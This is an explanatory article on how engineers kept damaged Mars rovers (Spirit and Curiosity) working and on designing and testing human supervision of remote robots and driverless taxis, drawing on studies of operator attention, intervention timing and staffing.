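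NASA's *Designing New Ways to Drive on Mars* describes how engineer Joe Melko's team prepared for the wheel's failure. They disabled the same wheel on a similar rover at JPL and ran hundreds of tests over different distances, slopes, directions and surfaces. The dragging wheel pulled the rover to the right. On sand, the wheel gradually dug a trench until the rover slowed to a crawl. The wheel also caught on rocks, because its designers had built it to grip them when climbing. To test this, Melko's team lay on the ground and held loose rocks in the wheel's path.

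The tests led to several changes in how the team drove:

- Spirit drove backwards, so that it pulled the bad wheel behind it instead of pushing it into the soil.
- The other wheels steered to the left to cancel the pull to the right.
- The amount of steering depended on the slope and the surface, so each kind of ground needed different commands.
- Drivers avoided climbing where they could, because uphill driving was hardest on five wheels.

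The navigation software caused a further difficulty because it normally straightened the wheels to drive straight ahead, which would have sent the damaged rover off to the right. Engineers set the software to treat the wheels as straight when they were turned. This corrected the rover's path, but anyone who later read the steering angles without knowing about the correction could have misjudged where the wheels were pointing. A workaround like this needs to be explained clearly wherever the affected numbers appear.

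In 2004 the wheel could still turn, and Melko estimated that it would last another 200 to 1,700 m if the team used it on every drive. The team planned to save it for climbs and for placing the arm precisely. This could extend its life considerably:

distance the rover can drive = distance left in the wheel / share of driving that uses the wheel

If the wheel had 1,000 m left and turned for only a fifth of the driving, the rover could travel 5,000 m before the wheel wore out. But dragging the wheel the rest of the way slowed the rover. In JPL's *NASA's Mars Rovers Roll Into Martian Winter*, Melko compared it to "dragging an anchor".

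In early 2006, one of Spirit's wheels stopped turning, a failure the team thought was permanent. Winter was approaching, and the rover had to reach a slope where its solar panels would catch enough sunlight. The team had practised driving on five wheels, but it feared that dragging the failed wheel through soft soil on the planned route could leave the rover stuck. Mars Daily reported that the drivers turned back downhill and headed for a different slope that looked easier to climb. Squyres said survival had to come before science until the rover reached safer ground.

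### What the dragged wheel uncovered

Spirit's dead wheel also dug a furrow as the rover drove, exposing soil below the surface. The Register's *Mars* (2007) reported that the rover found material that was 90% silica in one patch of this soil. Sky & Telescope's *Mars Rover Unearths Ancient Hot Springs* explains that the deposits suggest Mars had volcanic hot springs early in its history. The Planetary Society's *Silica Soils Near Home Plate, Spirit Sol 935* adds that such places could have been habitable.

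The team could not have counted on this discovery when it decided to keep driving. A later measurement with an instrument on the arm made scientists more confident that they could recognise silica-rich rock from a distance, according to Astronomy's *Spirit Rover faces circuitous route*. They then planned to look for more of it along the rover's route. When Opportunity's right front wheel showed more friction in 2009, its drivers also drove it backwards for a few sols.

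Dragging the wheel also continued to cause problems. In early 2009 Spirit stopped short on a drive, apparently because of a partly buried rock beside the dead wheel, which is visible in a picture in JPL's *Spirit Resumes Driving* (2009). Universe Today reported that on 28 March that year the wheel turned up bright, sulphur-rich soil near Home Plate. Scientists were pleased with the find, but a wheel that uncovers soil so easily can also sink into it.

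### Trapped in soft soil

In May 2009 Spirit broke through a crust of firmer soil into soft sand and never got out. Its dead right front wheel reduced traction and added drag, but a healthy rover might have broken through too, because the crust hid the sand. Months later, JPL's *Right Front Wheel Rotations* said it was unclear whether Spirit could escape even if that wheel worked again.

The question came up because the wheel had just turned. The rover had been dragging it for more than three years when engineers tested it in December 2009 and found signs that it might move. The wheel rotated during a drive on sol 2117 but stopped near the end. By then the right rear wheel was also having problems, and the tests had revealed a voltage between the rover's electrical ground and its body, where there should have been none.

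The team reasonably believed that Spirit's wheel was dead, but that belief was partly out of date. A team could occasionally retest a failed part when it has time and the test is safe, instead of waiting for an emergency. Nobody knows whether an earlier test would have moved Spirit's wheel, or whether using the wheel would have caused the electrical problem sooner.

MIT researcher Karl Iagnemma argued that simulations could have kept Spirit from getting trapped. AIwire's *Could Simulations Have Kept Mars' Spirit Rover Rolling?* describes a program he developed with colleagues to calculate how a light rover moves through different soils. Its results were similar to those of real rover drives. But Spirit's drivers did not know about the sand under the crust, so his claim would be more convincing if the program had flagged the spot using only what they knew beforehand. The program might still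 have helped them by showing how badly a rover driving on five wheels would fare if the soil was softer than it looked.

### A new way to use Curiosity's drill

Spirit's team learned to move the rover with a broken part, but Curiosity's team had to find another way to do what a broken part did. Curiosity's drill has a feed, a motorised mechanism that slides the bit in and out. To take a sample, the rover's arm pressed two posts, one on each side of the bit, against a rock and held still while the feed pushed the bit forward. The feed then pulled back to line up the drill with a device that sieved the powder and measured it into portions. Curiosity had taken 15 samples this way.

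On 1 December 2016, the team learned that the drill feed had not moved. JPL's *Curiosity Rover Team Examining New Drill Hiatus* reports that the rover stopped driving and using its arm for science while engineers investigated. Lakdawalla (2017), in *Curiosity's balky drill*, reports from an interview with Steven Lee, the deputy project manager, that the most likely cause was a brake that holds the feed still when it is not in use. An electromagnet is supposed to pull the brake's two plates apart, but the rover has no sensor to show whether they have separated. A backup electromagnet produced the same result, so engineers suspected that debris or a displaced part was jamming the plates.

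The team soon resumed driving and tested the drill along the way. The team could try a higher voltage, use both electromagnets at once, switch the brake repeatedly or hold the drill at different angles. Each attempt needed commands that nobody had used on Mars, so engineers had to test them on Earth and consider whether they might overheat or strain other hardware. By March 2017 they could fully extend and retract the feed again.

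Then the rover scooped up some sand and vibrated it through the sieve for about 20 minutes, which was routine. Afterwards the feed was much worse. The team could not be certain that the vibration was responsible, because the rover had vibrated samples several times since the fault without this happening. But the team stopped all sampling, and Lee asked his engineers to work on drilling without the feed as well as on restoring it. A command that is safe for an undamaged robot may damage a worn one, so after a fault teams should review routine activities as well as new ones.

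To drill without the feed, engineers first had to get the bit out past the two posts. They pointed the drill at the sky, so that gravity might help separate the plates, and switched the brake many times. The bit moved about 60 mm. After a three-week pause while Mars was behind the Sun, they tried again, and on 9 August 2017 the bit reached its full extension of 110 mm. The team wanted to leave it there because the feed might never move again if they used it once more.

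The arm and the bit then had to take over several jobs:

| Job | Original method | New method | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadying the drill | Two posts press against the rock | Only the bit touches the rock | The bit could skid |
| Pushing the bit in | The feed moves it in a straight line | The whole arm moves | The hole may curve slightly, which makes the bit harder to pull out |
| Sieving the powder | A sieve removes coarse grains | The powder goes straight to the instruments, which have 1 mm screens | Coarser material may reach the instruments |
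| Measuring a portion | A chamber holds a set amount | The bit turns backwards over an inlet and lets powder fall out | Nobody knows exactly how much falls |

Tests on limestone, siltstone and sandstone showed that the bit could make a nearly straight hole without the posts. The forces on the arm were higher than any it had experienced on Mars, but within its design limits. Engineers also tried dropping the powder on the ground and scooping it up, but the slow scoop mostly pushed it around. Another option was to mix the powder with sand and subtract the sand's composition afterwards, but the sand would probably have hidden the signal scientists wanted. The chosen method was simpler, but some experiments in the SAM chemistry laboratory are sensitive to the amount of powder they receive.

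Early in 2018, after months of practice on Earth (JPL, *Curiosity Tests a New Way to Drill on Mars*), the rover drilled its first test hole with the new method. In May the team added percussion, the hammering that helps break hard rock (JPL, *NASA's Curiosity Rover Aims to Get Its Rhythm Back*, 2018). Curiosity collected a sample on 20 May, its first since October 2016, and delivered powder to its mineralogy laboratory on 31 May. During the roughly 19 months without new drilled samples, the rover had approached and climbed onto a new type of rock.

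The workaround has since become the normal method. Thompson (2026), in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4954–4960*, reports that Curiosity has drilled more than 20 rocks with it, so it has been used on more rocks than the original method. Farrand (2026), in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 5063-5069 Rocks and Chips*, reports that the team was finishing work at another drill hole, Nazca, in November 2026.

### Less power for the same rover

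Curiosity's nuclear power source produces less electricity each year. In the campaigns that Gaines and colleagues studied, the rover had energy to spare, but planners lacked the time to use it. Energy is now a tighter limit. Free (2026), in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 5056-5062*, describes resting the rover for some sols during a drilling campaign so its battery could recharge, and a test of running two activities at once.

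Doing two things at once saves energy because the rover's computer and some of its heaters have to run whenever it is awake. If these use 80 watts and two observations take an hour each, running both in the same hour saves 80 watt-hours. But the activities must not need the same equipment or disturb each other, so planners on Earth have more combinations to check.

Ordinary ground also limits the work. *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4982–4987* (Dries-Padilla, 2026) describes a wheel that came to rest on a rock, which restricted use of the arm. If a rover slips while its arm is extended, it can knock the instruments against the ground, so an operator has to know how the rover is standing as well as how far its arm can reach.

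### How damaged wheels changed the driving

Curiosity's wheels began to tear in its first Martian year. By October 2013 it had driven less than 4 km, and engineers were already alarmed by how fast the damage was growing. *Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage* (Rankin, Patel and colleagues, 2022) explains the two main causes. The rover was driving over pointed rocks fixed in the ground, which earlier rovers had not encountered. Its software also drove all the wheels at the same speed, even when some had to climb over a rock, which forced those wheels harder against the rock. The skin between the treads is only 0.75 mm thick. NASA's *Premature Wear of the MSL Wheels* concludes that tests before launch had not adequately represented the loads and ground the wheels would encounter.

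Lakdawalla (2014), in *Curiosity wheel damage*, notes that holes in Curiosity's wheels affected every day's operations and the choice of route, yet managers said the holes did not affect the rover's ability to drive. Both could be true, because the team was trying to prevent damage that would matter years later.

*Modeling risk perception for mars rover supervisory control*, a study from Duke University, compares how people supervised Curiosity before and after they discovered the damage. It identifies four features of operations that are sensitive to changes in perceived risk, and links them in what it calls a Rover Risk Perception Model. The engineering record in Rankin and colleagues shows what happened to each:

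| Factor in the Duke study | Change after the damage | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | Drives were typically shorter than 30 m, about as far as drivers could spot dangerous rocks | Autonomous drives have no distance limit if the rover stays on approved ground |
| Use of autonomous navigation | Formally restricted from sol 516 | Allowed again on all types of ground from sol 1781 |
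| Weighting of terrain risk | From sol 1127, a scale of 1 to 10 rated how much damage each type of ground was likely to cause | On sol 1798 the team lowered several ratings, including one from 6–10 to 2–6 |
| Mission planning | Planners changed the route to find gentler ground | Rover drivers still steer around sharp rocks |

The restriction on autonomous navigation lasted 1,265 sols, about three and a half Earth years. Curiosity was using the navigation software on sol 963, so the restriction cannot have been a complete ban throughout.

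Drivers may shorten a drive because they feel nervous, because a new rule requires it or because they cannot see far enough ahead, so these changes do not show that they overestimated the risk. The danger was also real. Matt Heverly, who drove the rover, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Top Speed on Mars* that 5 cm rocks were causing damage, while each pixel in the orbital pictures covered 25 cm. A rock that size fills only 4% of a pixel's area, so planners could not find it from orbit. To learn whether drivers overestimated the risk, a researcher would have to ask them how likely they thought damage was and compare their answers with what happened to the wheels.

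The Duke study recommends decision aids, other changes to the system or different training to help operators judge risk from a suitable starting point. Regular pictures of the wheels gave Curiosity's team some of this help by letting it compare its fears with measurements.

### When to relax a precaution

A sensible precaution can become wasteful after a few years. Curiosity's team dropped several of its wheel-protection rules for different reasons.

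Driving backwards reduced wear on the front and middle wheels in tests, so the team drove backwards as much as possible. Further tests showed that turning to face backwards also wore the wheels, which cancelled the benefit. The team now drives forward on gentle ground, and backwards on difficult ground only if there is a safe place to turn. After about 11 km, the wheels consistently wore more slowly than the terrain ratings predicted. Attempts to improve the ratings did not help, and the team stopped using them to estimate future damage after sol 2592.

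Inspections became less frequent because the damage was growing at a steady rate. Photographing all the wheels takes 2 to 2.5 hours, because the rover has to stow its arm, roll forward a little and unstow the arm several times. The team first wanted an inspection roughly every 100 m, then every 200 m, 500 m and finally 1,000 m. If each inspection takes 2.25 hours, doing one per kilometre instead of ten saves about 20 hours of rover time per kilometre.

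One way to judge a precaution is to compare what it prevents with what it costs:

keep the precaution if: reduction in the chance of harm × cost of the harm > cost of the precaution

The chance of harm is the hardest part to estimate, because a successful precaution removes the evidence that it is needed. If drivers avoid sharp rocks and the wheels stay in good condition, someone may conclude that the rocks were never very dangerous. For example, damage to Curiosity's wheels slowed after the team adopted new software that adjusts each wheel's speed to the ground, but the rover had also reached softer rock, and Rankin and colleagues say it is hard to tell which made the difference.

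On Earth, engineers can damage a test wheel without risking the rover. They drove one until it failed and found that a third tread would probably break about 3.6 km after the first. On Curiosity's left middle wheel, the third broke after 9.2 km. The team had decided in advance to hold a review when three treads had broken on one wheel, which in the tests happened at about 60% of the wheel's life. After the review, the team kept the existing rules because the damage was still growing slowly.

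That result was reassuring, but the wheels still needed care. By August 2021 only four treads had broken, but 28 of the 57 on the three most damaged wheels were at risk. None of the left front wheel's treads had broken, but its total crack length was greater than the average test wheel's when its third tread broke. Tests on artificial ground only roughly predict how a wheel will wear on Mars. In July 2026, after the rover had driven more than 37 km, Thompson still listed rocks that could damage the wheels among the hazards drivers check for.

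A team can make later reviews easier by recording a few things when it introduces a rule:

- the failure that the rule should prevent, and how
- the measurement that would show whether the danger is growing or shrinking
- the date, distance or event at which someone must review it
- the time, energy or science that it costs

The team should also consider how much warning it will get before a failure and whether it could reverse the failure. Wheel cracks grow slowly and show up in pictures, so the team could relax its inspections in steps and tighten them again if the damage accelerated. The drill feed could jam permanently without warning, so leaving it extended remained sensible even after many successful samples. A rule against moving the feed limits the team little as long as the arm can do the feed's job.

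Preparing for a worse failure can also make it safer to relax a rule. Engineers feared that loose pieces of a badly broken wheel could cut the cable to its motor. IEEE Spectrum's *If Necessary, Mars Rover Curiosity Could Rip Its Own Wheels Off* describes a manoeuvre that would tear away the loose part of the wheel, and *Rimmed Wheel Performance on the Mars Science Laboratory Scarecrow Rover* reports tests of driving on what was left. The team would consider the manoeuvre only after 14 treads had broken on one wheel. It does not expect to need it, but knowing that the rover could probably continue on a partial wheel makes gradually worsening damage less alarming.

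### Recoveries that did not work

Engineers have good reasons to write about a successful workaround, because it is useful to other missions and reflects well on the people who found it. After a workaround fails, the team may break up before anyone writes a full account.

This can make recoveries look more reliable than they are. Suppose teams try 20 workarounds and half succeed. If they publish accounts of all 10 successes but only two of the failures, a reader will find 12 accounts and may conclude that workarounds succeed 83% of the time. The reader could also misjudge which habits help, because the teams that failed may have run just as many tests on Earth and been just as inventive.

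The successful cases include some failures, which partly test the methods. Heating the lubricant barely helped Spirit's wheel, Curiosity's scoop could not pick up the dropped powder, and the terrain ratings did not predict wear well. Spirit's last months in the sand would be a better test, because the team that had learned to drive the rover on five wheels could not free it. A full comparison would list, for each attempt, what the engineers tried, what their tests on Earth predicted and how far the rover moved.

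## Designing and testing the oversight of a distant robot

People who remotely supervise vehicles on Earth work under very different conditions from a Mars team, but they can't always stop a machine in time either. In the experiment by Schrank and colleagues, people needed about seven seconds just to accept a vehicle's request for help. A car that kept moving at 50 km/h would travel 97 m in that time. A slow rover drives about as far in the 40 minutes it takes for a picture to reach Earth and a stop command to get back to Mars.

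### What carries over from Mars

Some lessons from the Mars rovers apply better than others to supervising road vehicles or delivery robots. A Mars team has dozens of specialists and hours to think about one robot, while someone who supervises vehicles or delivery robots may have taken a short training course and have seconds to respond while watching many machines.

| Difference on Earth | What still holds | What does not |
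|---|---|---|
| Seconds or minutes to answer | People should settle in advance what the robot does while it waits | Discussing each choice until everyone agrees |
| Many robots for each person | Damage changes what a robot can safely do | Learning one robot's quirks over years |
| Less training | A likely cause and the evidence for it are more useful than a bare event | Relying on an expert eye to read raw data |
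| People and traffic nearby | The robot needs a safe state it can reach by itself | Assuming that a robot which stands still harms nobody |
| Someone can fetch the robot | The team should find the cause of a fault before using the robot again | Working around broken parts for years |

The methods that transfer best from rovers to other robots are those a team can complete before anything goes wrong. Before Perseverance sets off, its planners mark areas it must avoid. A delivery company can likewise mark a steep ramp on its map, and every robot will avoid it no matter how busy the supervisors are.

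Skills that depend on knowing one machine carry over badly to supervising many. Rover scientists learned over months what a single arm could reach, while a supervisor with 30 robots may see each of them for a few minutes a day. If one robot has a weak brake, the supervisor probably won't remember which, so the display has to show the fault next to that robot's request.

The laboratory results on viewpoint should apply to remote supervisors better than the fieldwork on presence does. The people who diagnosed Rollin' Justin's errors did better with a view from outside the robot, and they worked alone with little time to get to know it, much as a remote supervisor does. The rover scientists' feeling of being on Mars took years of shared work to develop, and nobody has shown that a supervisor who switches between machines could acquire it or would benefit from it.

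### How long an answer takes

Schrank and colleagues seated each participant at seven screens showing the vehicle's camera images, its technical state, a list of requests and a map. After accepting a request, participants took about half a minute to clear a vehicle to drive on, and 45 to 54 seconds to draw a path round a parked car or choose another route.

The extra memory task did not slow people down in accepting requests. With the harder version, they took about seven seconds longer to solve the problem than with the easier version, but not significantly longer than with no extra task. This is odd, but everyone did the trials without the extra task first, so practice may have hidden some of the slowdown in the later trials. People's ratings of their own awareness fell from about 7.6 to 6.0 on a scale from −5 to 13, and their workload rose from about 6.5 to 10.3 on a scale from 1 to 21.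 Schrank and colleagues suggest giving other duties, such as talking to passengers, to someone else.

Real answers will often take longer. The participants had rehearsed all three problems, and they dealt with one vehicle at a time.

When the researchers wrote, German law allowed remote operation on public roads only for vehicles that could reach a safe state by themselves. This rule doesn't help when the vehicle fails to recognise that it has a problem.

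### Noticing a robot that has not asked

A supervisor who has to spot trouble without an alarm must be looking at the right robot. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, studied what draws people's eyes. Twelve people with no special training each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots, which were working in a kitchen or living room or searching a hallway. Each robot had three camera views, and an eye tracker recorded when a viewer's gaze jumped from one robot to the other. For each kind of activity, the researchers calculated:

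attraction score = share of gaze jumps that landed on the activity / share of time the activity took up

If a robot spends 10% of its time gripping things, but 20% of the jumps are to a robot that is gripping, the score is 2. Fine movements of the arm and gripper, and actions with an obvious goal, scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1.

The low score for idle robots is worrying because a stuck robot often looks idle. The videos did not test whether people could find faults, and nobody had to intervene, so the result doesn't show that supervisors overlook stuck robots. But it fits a complaint from an expert operator in a search-and-rescue experiment, described in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022). He said he had no way of knowing that a robot had a motor fault until he got round to it and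 saw that it hadn't moved.

Zhou and colleagues hope that designers will adapt robots' behaviour to each operator's habits. They measured viewers' agreement about which actions were worth looking at, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Agreement was 0.24 across all 12 people, but between 0.54 and 0.70 among the four who watched the same kind of scene. The robots' activity seems to strongly affect what people pay attention to, so designers should probably fit the display to the task before they fit it to the person. Differences between individuals are also hard to interpret because everyone watched a different combination of videos and spoke aloud to the robots in their own way.

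The tool that Zhou and colleagues built also replays people's gaze and asks them why they looked where they did. A language model then groups the answers into patterns, which the person can correct. Participants rated the helpfulness of the resulting summaries 5.9 out of 7 on average, but one could not tell whether the replay brought back a memory or "makes me fake remember". Incident investigators have the same problem, so it's better to ask operators what they saw before showing them the recording.

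### Stepping in too early

Once supervisors notice a difficulty, they have to decide whether the robot can solve it alone. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) examined how experience affects this decision. Their 27 participants, staff and doctoral students at two Australian research institutions, watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 knew something about robotics but not this simulator, and five were experienced.

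Participants could step in once per tunnel by setting a waypoint for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording up to that moment. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much ground the robot would have covered. They had built a failure into every tunnel, and judged people's timing against the moment when the robot had been stuck there for ten seconds.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, often as soon as the robot stalled near a wall. More experienced people waited longer because the robot sometimes freed itself. After they intervened, it covered more ground than it would have alone, whereas after a novice intervened, it covered about the same amount. Experienced people pointed the robot away from the trouble, but in one tunnel, novices and people with some knowledge of robotics sent it into a narrow passage without realising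 that it would struggle there.

In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It kept moving for most of the run, then turned back into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this. A robot that keeps moving in the wrong direction gives a supervisor much less warning than one that has stopped.

Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. That would be useful when it gets stuck, but nothing in the third tunnel would have triggered a request from its software. A company also can't choose supervisors by their confidence, because novices rated theirs at 7.0 out of 10 and experienced people at 6.8, while the middle group gave 4.2. Eight of the 27 participants did not complete this question.

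Only five participants were experienced, so these comparisons are shaky. The statistics also seem to treat the 108 trials as independent, although each person completed four, so the differences between the groups are probably less certain than the reported p-values suggest. Because people had only one chance to help, some may have waited longer to use it than they would at work.

Operators can also do damage by stepping in. An operator interviewed by Robinson and colleagues recalled an earlier run in a cave, when the operators did not trust the robots, took control, rolled them over and broke some of the hardware. He recommended that new operators first watch the robots work alone. This is good advice, but the training should also include runs in which the robots fail to recover, or new operators will learn only to wait.

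### When operators doubted they were needed

Robinson and colleagues analysed 16 search missions. The first four each lasted an hour and took place in natural caves, where operators drove the robots directly for only 3.6% of the time. This made the researchers wonder how much the operators contributed, so they ran a controlled experiment of 12 half-hour missions on an outdoor course in Brisbane. Three or four ground robots searched for 16 objects, such as helmets, ropes and a dummy survivor. Two operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, split the missions equally. In half of the missions the operator could direct the robots, and in the other half the robots chose where to go.

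With direction from an operator, the teams found 90 of the 96 objects. Robinson and colleagues report that the robots found 81 when they chose their own way, but the paper's lists for each mission add up to 79. The larger figure apparently includes two objects that the operator reviewed only after time ran out.

| Course | Operator | Objects found with direction | Objects found without direction |
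|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | Second | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | First | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | Second | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | First | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | Second | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | 90 | 79 |

Seven of the 11 extra objects came from one pair of missions, in which an added obstacle had left only a narrow gap and the robots without direction could not reach the ground beyond it. In the other five pairs, the totals were 76 with direction and 72 without.

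After watching the robots work alone, one operator concluded that it was best to "just leave them be" unless there was a clear reason to intervene. Robinson and colleagues describe a possible shift from "operator as necessary" to "operator as optional". The figures support this for most missions, but not for the one with the narrow gap. An operator who rarely makes a difference may still be worth having if the rare cases are serious, and an average over all missions will understate that benefit. An operator who has watched many good runs may also be slower to step in during a bad one, but the experiment did not test this.

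People still partly supervised the robots in the missions without direction. The operator confirmed every object because the software produced many false alarms, and safety staff walked behind the robots ready to stop them. The mission with direction came first in every pair, so the operator already knew the course when he reviewed the robots' finds in the second. This may partly explain why he looked at new finds sooner in the missions without direction, after 68 seconds on average instead of 103. Another likely reason is that he had no robots to direct. Safety staff made three emergency stops without direction and two with it, which is too few to compare.

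The operators also said they could not always understand why the robots behaved as they did, even when the robots scored as well as the operators had. Scientists who directed a robot in the Atacama desert had the same difficulty when it worked more independently. The problem seems to affect both a distant science team and a single operator with several robots.

### What driverless taxi companies have disclosed

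Driverless taxi companies supervise far larger fleets than these experiments did, but outsiders know little about how well that supervision works. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The next day Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that remote staff "provide guidance" and do not drive the cars. He also confirmed that some of them work in the Philippines, according to the Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies that uses staff abroad.

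Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one person for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once.

None of the seven companies would say how often staff help the cars, according to the Office of Senator Markey. Waymo's figures at least set an upper limit on the time its staff can spend on each ride:

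70 people × 168 hours a week / 400,000 rides = 0.029 hours, or about 1.8 minutes per ride

If each request took 30 seconds, the staff could answer at most three or four per ride. The true number could be far lower, because staff also spend time waiting for requests. The limit therefore doesn't show whether a typical car requests help on every ride or on one ride in a hundred.

Markey worried that information might reach staff abroad too late. Waymo put the delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those overseas, according to The Verge News. People in the German experiment took half a minute or more to solve a problem, so an extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a stopped car needs advice.

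Delay matters more if someone drives the car remotely. According to an article from The Verge, copied by TechYes, Tesla's staff may do this at up to 10 mph as a last resort. At that speed, a car travels about 1.1 m during a quarter-second delay. Waymo told Markey that its staff could move a stopped car in rare circumstances but had never done so on American roads.

Waymo's cars can also reject advice from remote staff, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). This safeguard is useful if the car's sensors contradict the advice, but much weaker when the car asks for help because its sensors can't settle the question. Markey's report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation that casts doubt on whether the cars reliably ignore bad advice.

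Markey wants federal regulators to oversee remote assistance, and the companies are defending their business, so neither side is neutral. To judge remote assistance, a regulator would need at least the number of requests per thousand miles, the longest waits and the share of answers that were wrong. The companies' descriptions of careful hiring and training can't replace those figures.

### A design procedure

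It is better to begin a design with the decisions people must make, although designers can easily begin with screens and then look for something useful to put on them. The table shows three such decisions for an imaginary hospital delivery robot.

| Decision that a person keeps | Information the person needs | Safe state meanwhile | How long it stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to go through another ward when a corridor is blocked | A map, camera pictures of both routes and what the robot is carrying | Parked by a wall, clear of doors | Until the delivery becomes urgent |
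| Whether to carry on with a slipping wheel | Recent slip and motor current, and any slopes ahead | Parked on a level floor with its brakes on | Until the battery runs low |
| Whether to return to work after hitting someone | Recordings from before the contact and a report from someone on site | Switched off, out of the way | As long as necessary |

People should make a decision themselves if they know something the robot doesn't or if someone has to answer for the result, provided they have enough time. If a child runs in front of the robot, it has to brake by itself, so people have to set the rules and test them beforehand.

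The supervisor needs enough information to perceive the problem, understand it and predict what each answer will lead to. For the blocked corridor, an outside view on a map shows where the robot is relative to the obstacle, and the supervisor can check that view against the camera images. The display should also distinguish a sensor that found nothing from one that has stopped working. A robot should report a motor fault without waiting for someone to look.

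**The safe state.** A robot that stops in front of a fire door may be in more danger of hurting people than one that keeps moving, so "stop" is not precise enough. Designers have to specify where the robot should stop, what it should switch off and how long it can stay there. A state is suitable only if:

time it stays safe > time in the queue + time to accept the request + time to decide

If the robot can block a corridor for only two minutes but its requests sometimes go unanswered for three, it needs a better place to stop or a rule for moving on without an answer.

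For each choice, the robot should record what its sensors measured, which options its software evaluated and which limits ruled out the rejected options. Perseverance's planners get much of this from the Caspian replay. When a person is involved, the record should also include what was on the supervisor's screen, what the supervisor answered and whether the robot followed the answer. Without a record of the screen, an investigator can't tell whether the supervisor was careless or responded reasonably to a misleading picture.

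**Limits after damage.** When a part wears out, the robot's navigation software, the supervisor's display and the written rules should all change together. One way to do this is to keep each robot's limits in a single file that all the programs read. If a technician lowers the steepest permitted slope from 8 to 4 degrees, the navigation software stops choosing the ramp, and the display shows the supervisor the reason. As with Curiosity's wheels, someone has to decide when to review the new limit.

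Anyone who supervises the robot or stands next to it should be able to stop it without asking permission. After a serious fault, only someone who has seen the evidence should be able to restart it. A remote stop command can't reach the robot if the link has failed, so the robot should also stop by itself after a set time without a signal from the control room. Managers have to accept some unnecessary stops, because supervisors who get into trouble for each one will soon hesitate to stop the robot.

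### How many operators

Suppose 30 robots each ask for help twice an hour, and each request takes an operator 3 minutes:

30 × 2 × 3 = 180 minutes of work per hour

Four operators have 240 working minutes per hour between them, and the requests take up 180 of those, or 75%. If a shared fault, such as a bad software update, triples the requests, the work rises to 540 minutes per hour, enough to occupy nine operators without a pause. Keeping each operator only 75% busy would take 12 operators.

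The simple average leaves out waiting time. Requests come in clusters, and an operator's earlier idle time doesn't help when several arrive at once. Suppose four operators are each busy 75% of the time. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length, predicts that about half the requests will have to wait, and that those will wait 3 minutes on average. A robot that can stand safely for only two minutes would therefore often be in trouble on an ordinary day.

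It also leaves out what happens when the operators can't keep up. Four of them can answer 80 requests an hour. If each running robot now asks six times an hour and stops until it gets an answer, 13 running robots are enough to keep all four operators busy:

80 / 6 = 13.3

The other 17 would be standing still at any moment, either waiting for help or getting it. If they stop in corridors or traffic lanes, they become a hazard.

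Several other things are missing from the calculation:

- Operators need time to work out what is happening when they switch robots. An extra 30 seconds per request would raise their workload from 75% to 87.5%.
- One serious accident can occupy an operator for an hour, which leaves three people for the other 29 robots.
- Someone has to look for robots that are in trouble but have not asked for help.
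- Operators need breaks, and keeping one seat filled all week takes 168 hours, or more than four full-time jobs.

The 3 minutes are also an assumption. The German participants took about a minute, including the time to accept the request, and at that speed the same requests would fill only 25% of four operators' time. A company should measure its own times, including the longest ones, before deciding how many robots each person can supervise.

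When every robot has the same fault, such as a bad update, it may be better to let one person restrict or stop the whole fleet while an engineer finds the cause. Nine operators would solve the same problem over and over, perhaps in different ways. With one person in control, the company needs fewer spare operators, but it must have somewhere safe for 30 robots to stop at once.

### Tests before and during use

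A team learns little about oversight from a demonstration in which everything works. It has to cause problems deliberately, in a simulator or a closed area, and find out what people notice.

| Test | How to run it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Injected fault | Freeze one camera's picture while everything else looks normal | Nobody notices a problem without an alarm |
| Degraded robot | Weaken one motor and enter new limits | Some programs still use the old limits |
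| Missing expert | Introduce a fault while the person who usually explains it is unavailable | Nobody else can interpret the data |
| Cut link | Break the connection just after someone sends a command | Staff assume that the robot received it |

The tests should include robots that behave like the one in the third tunnel, which kept moving but did nothing useful. Some faults should occur just after a shift change, to check the handover, and some while several other robots need help. Operators should know that tests happen but not when. The tests should involve the people who will do the job, because experts may cope with a display that confuses a newcomer.

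Detection time runs from when the fault begins until the operator reports it or acts on it. The team should count missed faults separately. If operators find five of ten faults in 20 seconds each and never find the rest, an average of 20 seconds is misleading because it leaves out the faults they missed.

The team measures how accurately operators diagnose faults by asking them for the cause before revealing it. Some trials should have two faults and some none, so that operators can't succeed by always blaming the same part. An answer of "I don't know" should score higher than a confident wrong answer, because it usually leads someone to look for more evidence.

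To test how well operators predict the robot's behavior, the team can pause the simulation, as in SAGAT, and ask them what the robot will do in the next 30 seconds. The team then resumes the simulation and compares their answers with what the robot does. With a real robot, operators can write down their predictions before the next picture arrives.

The team should set the pass marks before it sees any results. The design determines the pass mark for detection time. If a robot can stand safely in a corridor for five minutes, and people need two minutes to understand a fault and respond, they have to notice the fault within three minutes.

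A small number of successes proves less than it seems to. If operators detect all 20 injected faults, the true rate of missed faults could still be as high as 14%, because a team that misses 14% would pass such a test about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 0.05

To test whether operators improve the results, the team can run the same missions with and without their help, as Robinson and colleagues did, but it should vary which comes first. It should also report difficult and easy missions separately.

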